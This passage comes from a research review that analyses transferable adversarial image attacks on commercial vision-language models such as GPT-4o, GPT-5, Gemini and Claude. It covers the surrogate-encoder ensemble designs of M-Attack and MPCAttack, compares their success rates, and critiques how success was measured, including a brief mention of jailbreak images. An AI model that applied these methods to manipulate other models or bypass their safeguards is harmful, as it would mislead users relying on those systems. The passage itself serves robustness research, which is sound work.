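The 95% figure depends on a generous threshold. In the M-Attack tests, each commercial model described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

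Their keyword test is easier to interpret. They labelled each target picture by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered image. On GPT-4o, 82% of descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% more than half, and 13% all of them. At least 13 of the 100 images therefore counted as successes under the similarity score even though their descriptions matched no keywords.

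AttackVLM matched at least one keyword for 8% of images on GPT-4o at each of three budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255), although it almost never succeeded by the similarity score. Because the rate stayed the same when the budget quadrupled, these matches probably come from words that the two pictures' descriptions share by chance. M-Attack's 82% is far above this level, so the transfer is real, but the attack usually conveys only part of the target picture.

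### Surrogates trained in different ways

M-Attack's three surrogates were all CLIP encoders. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, argue that such an ensemble is too uniform, because each way of training a model captures only some of what is in an image. Their attack, MPCAttack, also uses three surrogates, but each had a different kind of training:

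- CLIP learned to match images with captions.
- InternVL3-1B is a small vision-language model that learned to answer questions about images.
- DINOv2 learned from images alone, without captions or labels.

MPCAttack joins the surrogates' vectors for the altered image into one long vector, instead of averaging three separate similarities. It compares this vector with the corresponding vectors for the original photograph and the target picture, and moves the altered image away from the original and towards the target. It also uses InternVL3 to caption the original and the target, and adds CLIP's vectors for those captions to the comparison.

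Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 from Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. The budget was 16/255 and the similarity score had to exceed 0.5. They also reran M-Attack under these conditions, so the targeted success rates below are comparable.

| Target model | M-Attack, ImageNet | MPCAttack, ImageNet | M-Attack, Flickr30K | MPCAttack, Flickr30K |
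|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 78.4% | 9.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 88.0% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 49.2% | 78.9% | 5.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.5% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 15.5% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 57.6% here, compared with 95% in its developers' test. The higher threshold probably explains most of the difference, since 57.6% is close to the 54% of descriptions that matched more than half of the keywords.

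MPCAttack beat M-Attack on every model, by 19 points on average on ImageNet. Both attacks use three surrogates and the same budget and number of steps, so none of these can explain the gain. The greater diversity of MPCAttack's surrogates is a plausible cause, but the two attacks also differ in loss function, use of captions and cropping. FOA-Attack, which refines M-Attack's matching and adjusts each encoder's weight during the attack, beat M-Attack by only three points on average. So changing the matching rule doesn't always bring a large gain, although MPCAttack's rule might.

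The ablation gives some support to both explanations. Removing any one of the three surrogates lowered success on the open models, and so did optimising them separately instead of jointly. But removing a surrogate reduces the number of models as well as their variety. A cleaner test of diversity would compare three CLIP encoders with the three mixed surrogates under the same loss.

CLIP mattered most of the three. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between CLIP's vectors and those of the target models' vision encoders, which agrees with earlier evidence that a varied ensemble works best when one member resembles the target. Whether the target belonged to the same model family as a surrogate had less effect on the gain than might be expected. MPCAttack had its highest success rate among the open models, 88.7%, on InternVL3-8B, a larger relative of one surrogate, but M-Attack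 fooled that model 68.1% of the time without any InternVL surrogate. MPCAttack's advantage over M-Attack was larger on GLM-4.1V (27 points), which has no relative in the ensemble, than on InternVL3-8B (21 points).

The group also tested model size by replacing InternVL3-1B with the 2-billion-parameter version, which improved transfer but took more computation. Newer surrogates didn't always help. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 made transfer worse, and replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 made little difference.

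### How robust Claude was

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks exceptionally robust on ImageNet but not on Flickr30K. On ImageNet, MPCAttack made it describe the target picture only 8.2% of the time. Claude was also much harder to fool than GPT-4o or Gemini in the M-Attack paper. On Flickr30K, however, both attacks fooled Claude more often than Gemini, and M-Attack did almost as well on Claude as on GPT-4o.

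On ImageNet, the judge compared a model's description of the altered image with the same model's description of the target picture, while on Flickr30K it compared the model's description with captions written by people. Li, Xu and colleagues think success was lower on Flickr30K because each photograph has five captions that emphasise different things, and one short description can't cover them all. This would lower every model's rate, so it doesn't explain why Claude's rose.

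The untargeted results on ImageNet suggest that Claude's descriptions vary more than other models' do. An untargeted attack succeeds when the description of the altered image no longer resembles the description of the original. Two attacks with success rates of 5% and 8% on GPT-5 reached 36% and 42% on Claude. Claude's vision may be more sensitive to noise, or its wording may simply change from one image to the next. If its wording does change this way, some descriptions of a successfully altered image would also fail to match Claude's description of the target image, and Claude would appear more robust to targeted attacks than it is. Collecting several descriptions of each unaltered photograph would distinguish between these explanations.

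Chuan Liu's group avoided this problem in their June 2025 results by checking only for an object's name, which could be one reason Claude appeared less robust there. Another could be a larger and more varied set of encoders. The figures come from different targets, prompts and judges, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

### Superseded models and simple tasks

Newer models have replaced all the commercial systems tested in these experiments. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 and both Claude Sonnet models are several generations old. The newest target, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the previous section concern jailbreak images tailored to each request, so they don't show how easily altering a photograph can change those models' descriptions of it.

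The newer GPT-5 did not appear more robust to these attacks than GPT-4o. On ImageNet, M-Attack and MPCAttack each succeeded about 10 percentage points more often against GPT-5, and on Flickr30K the two models were nearly equally vulnerable.

The tasks were also simple. In the MPCAttack experiments, for example, the commercial models had to describe each image in one sentence of at most 20 words. Such a sentence has room for little beyond the most prominent object, so a model that reports a cat might still mention the dog if asked what else was in the picture. *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* criticises existing tests for covering little beyond object classification and short captions, and adds open-ended questions and the reading of text in images.
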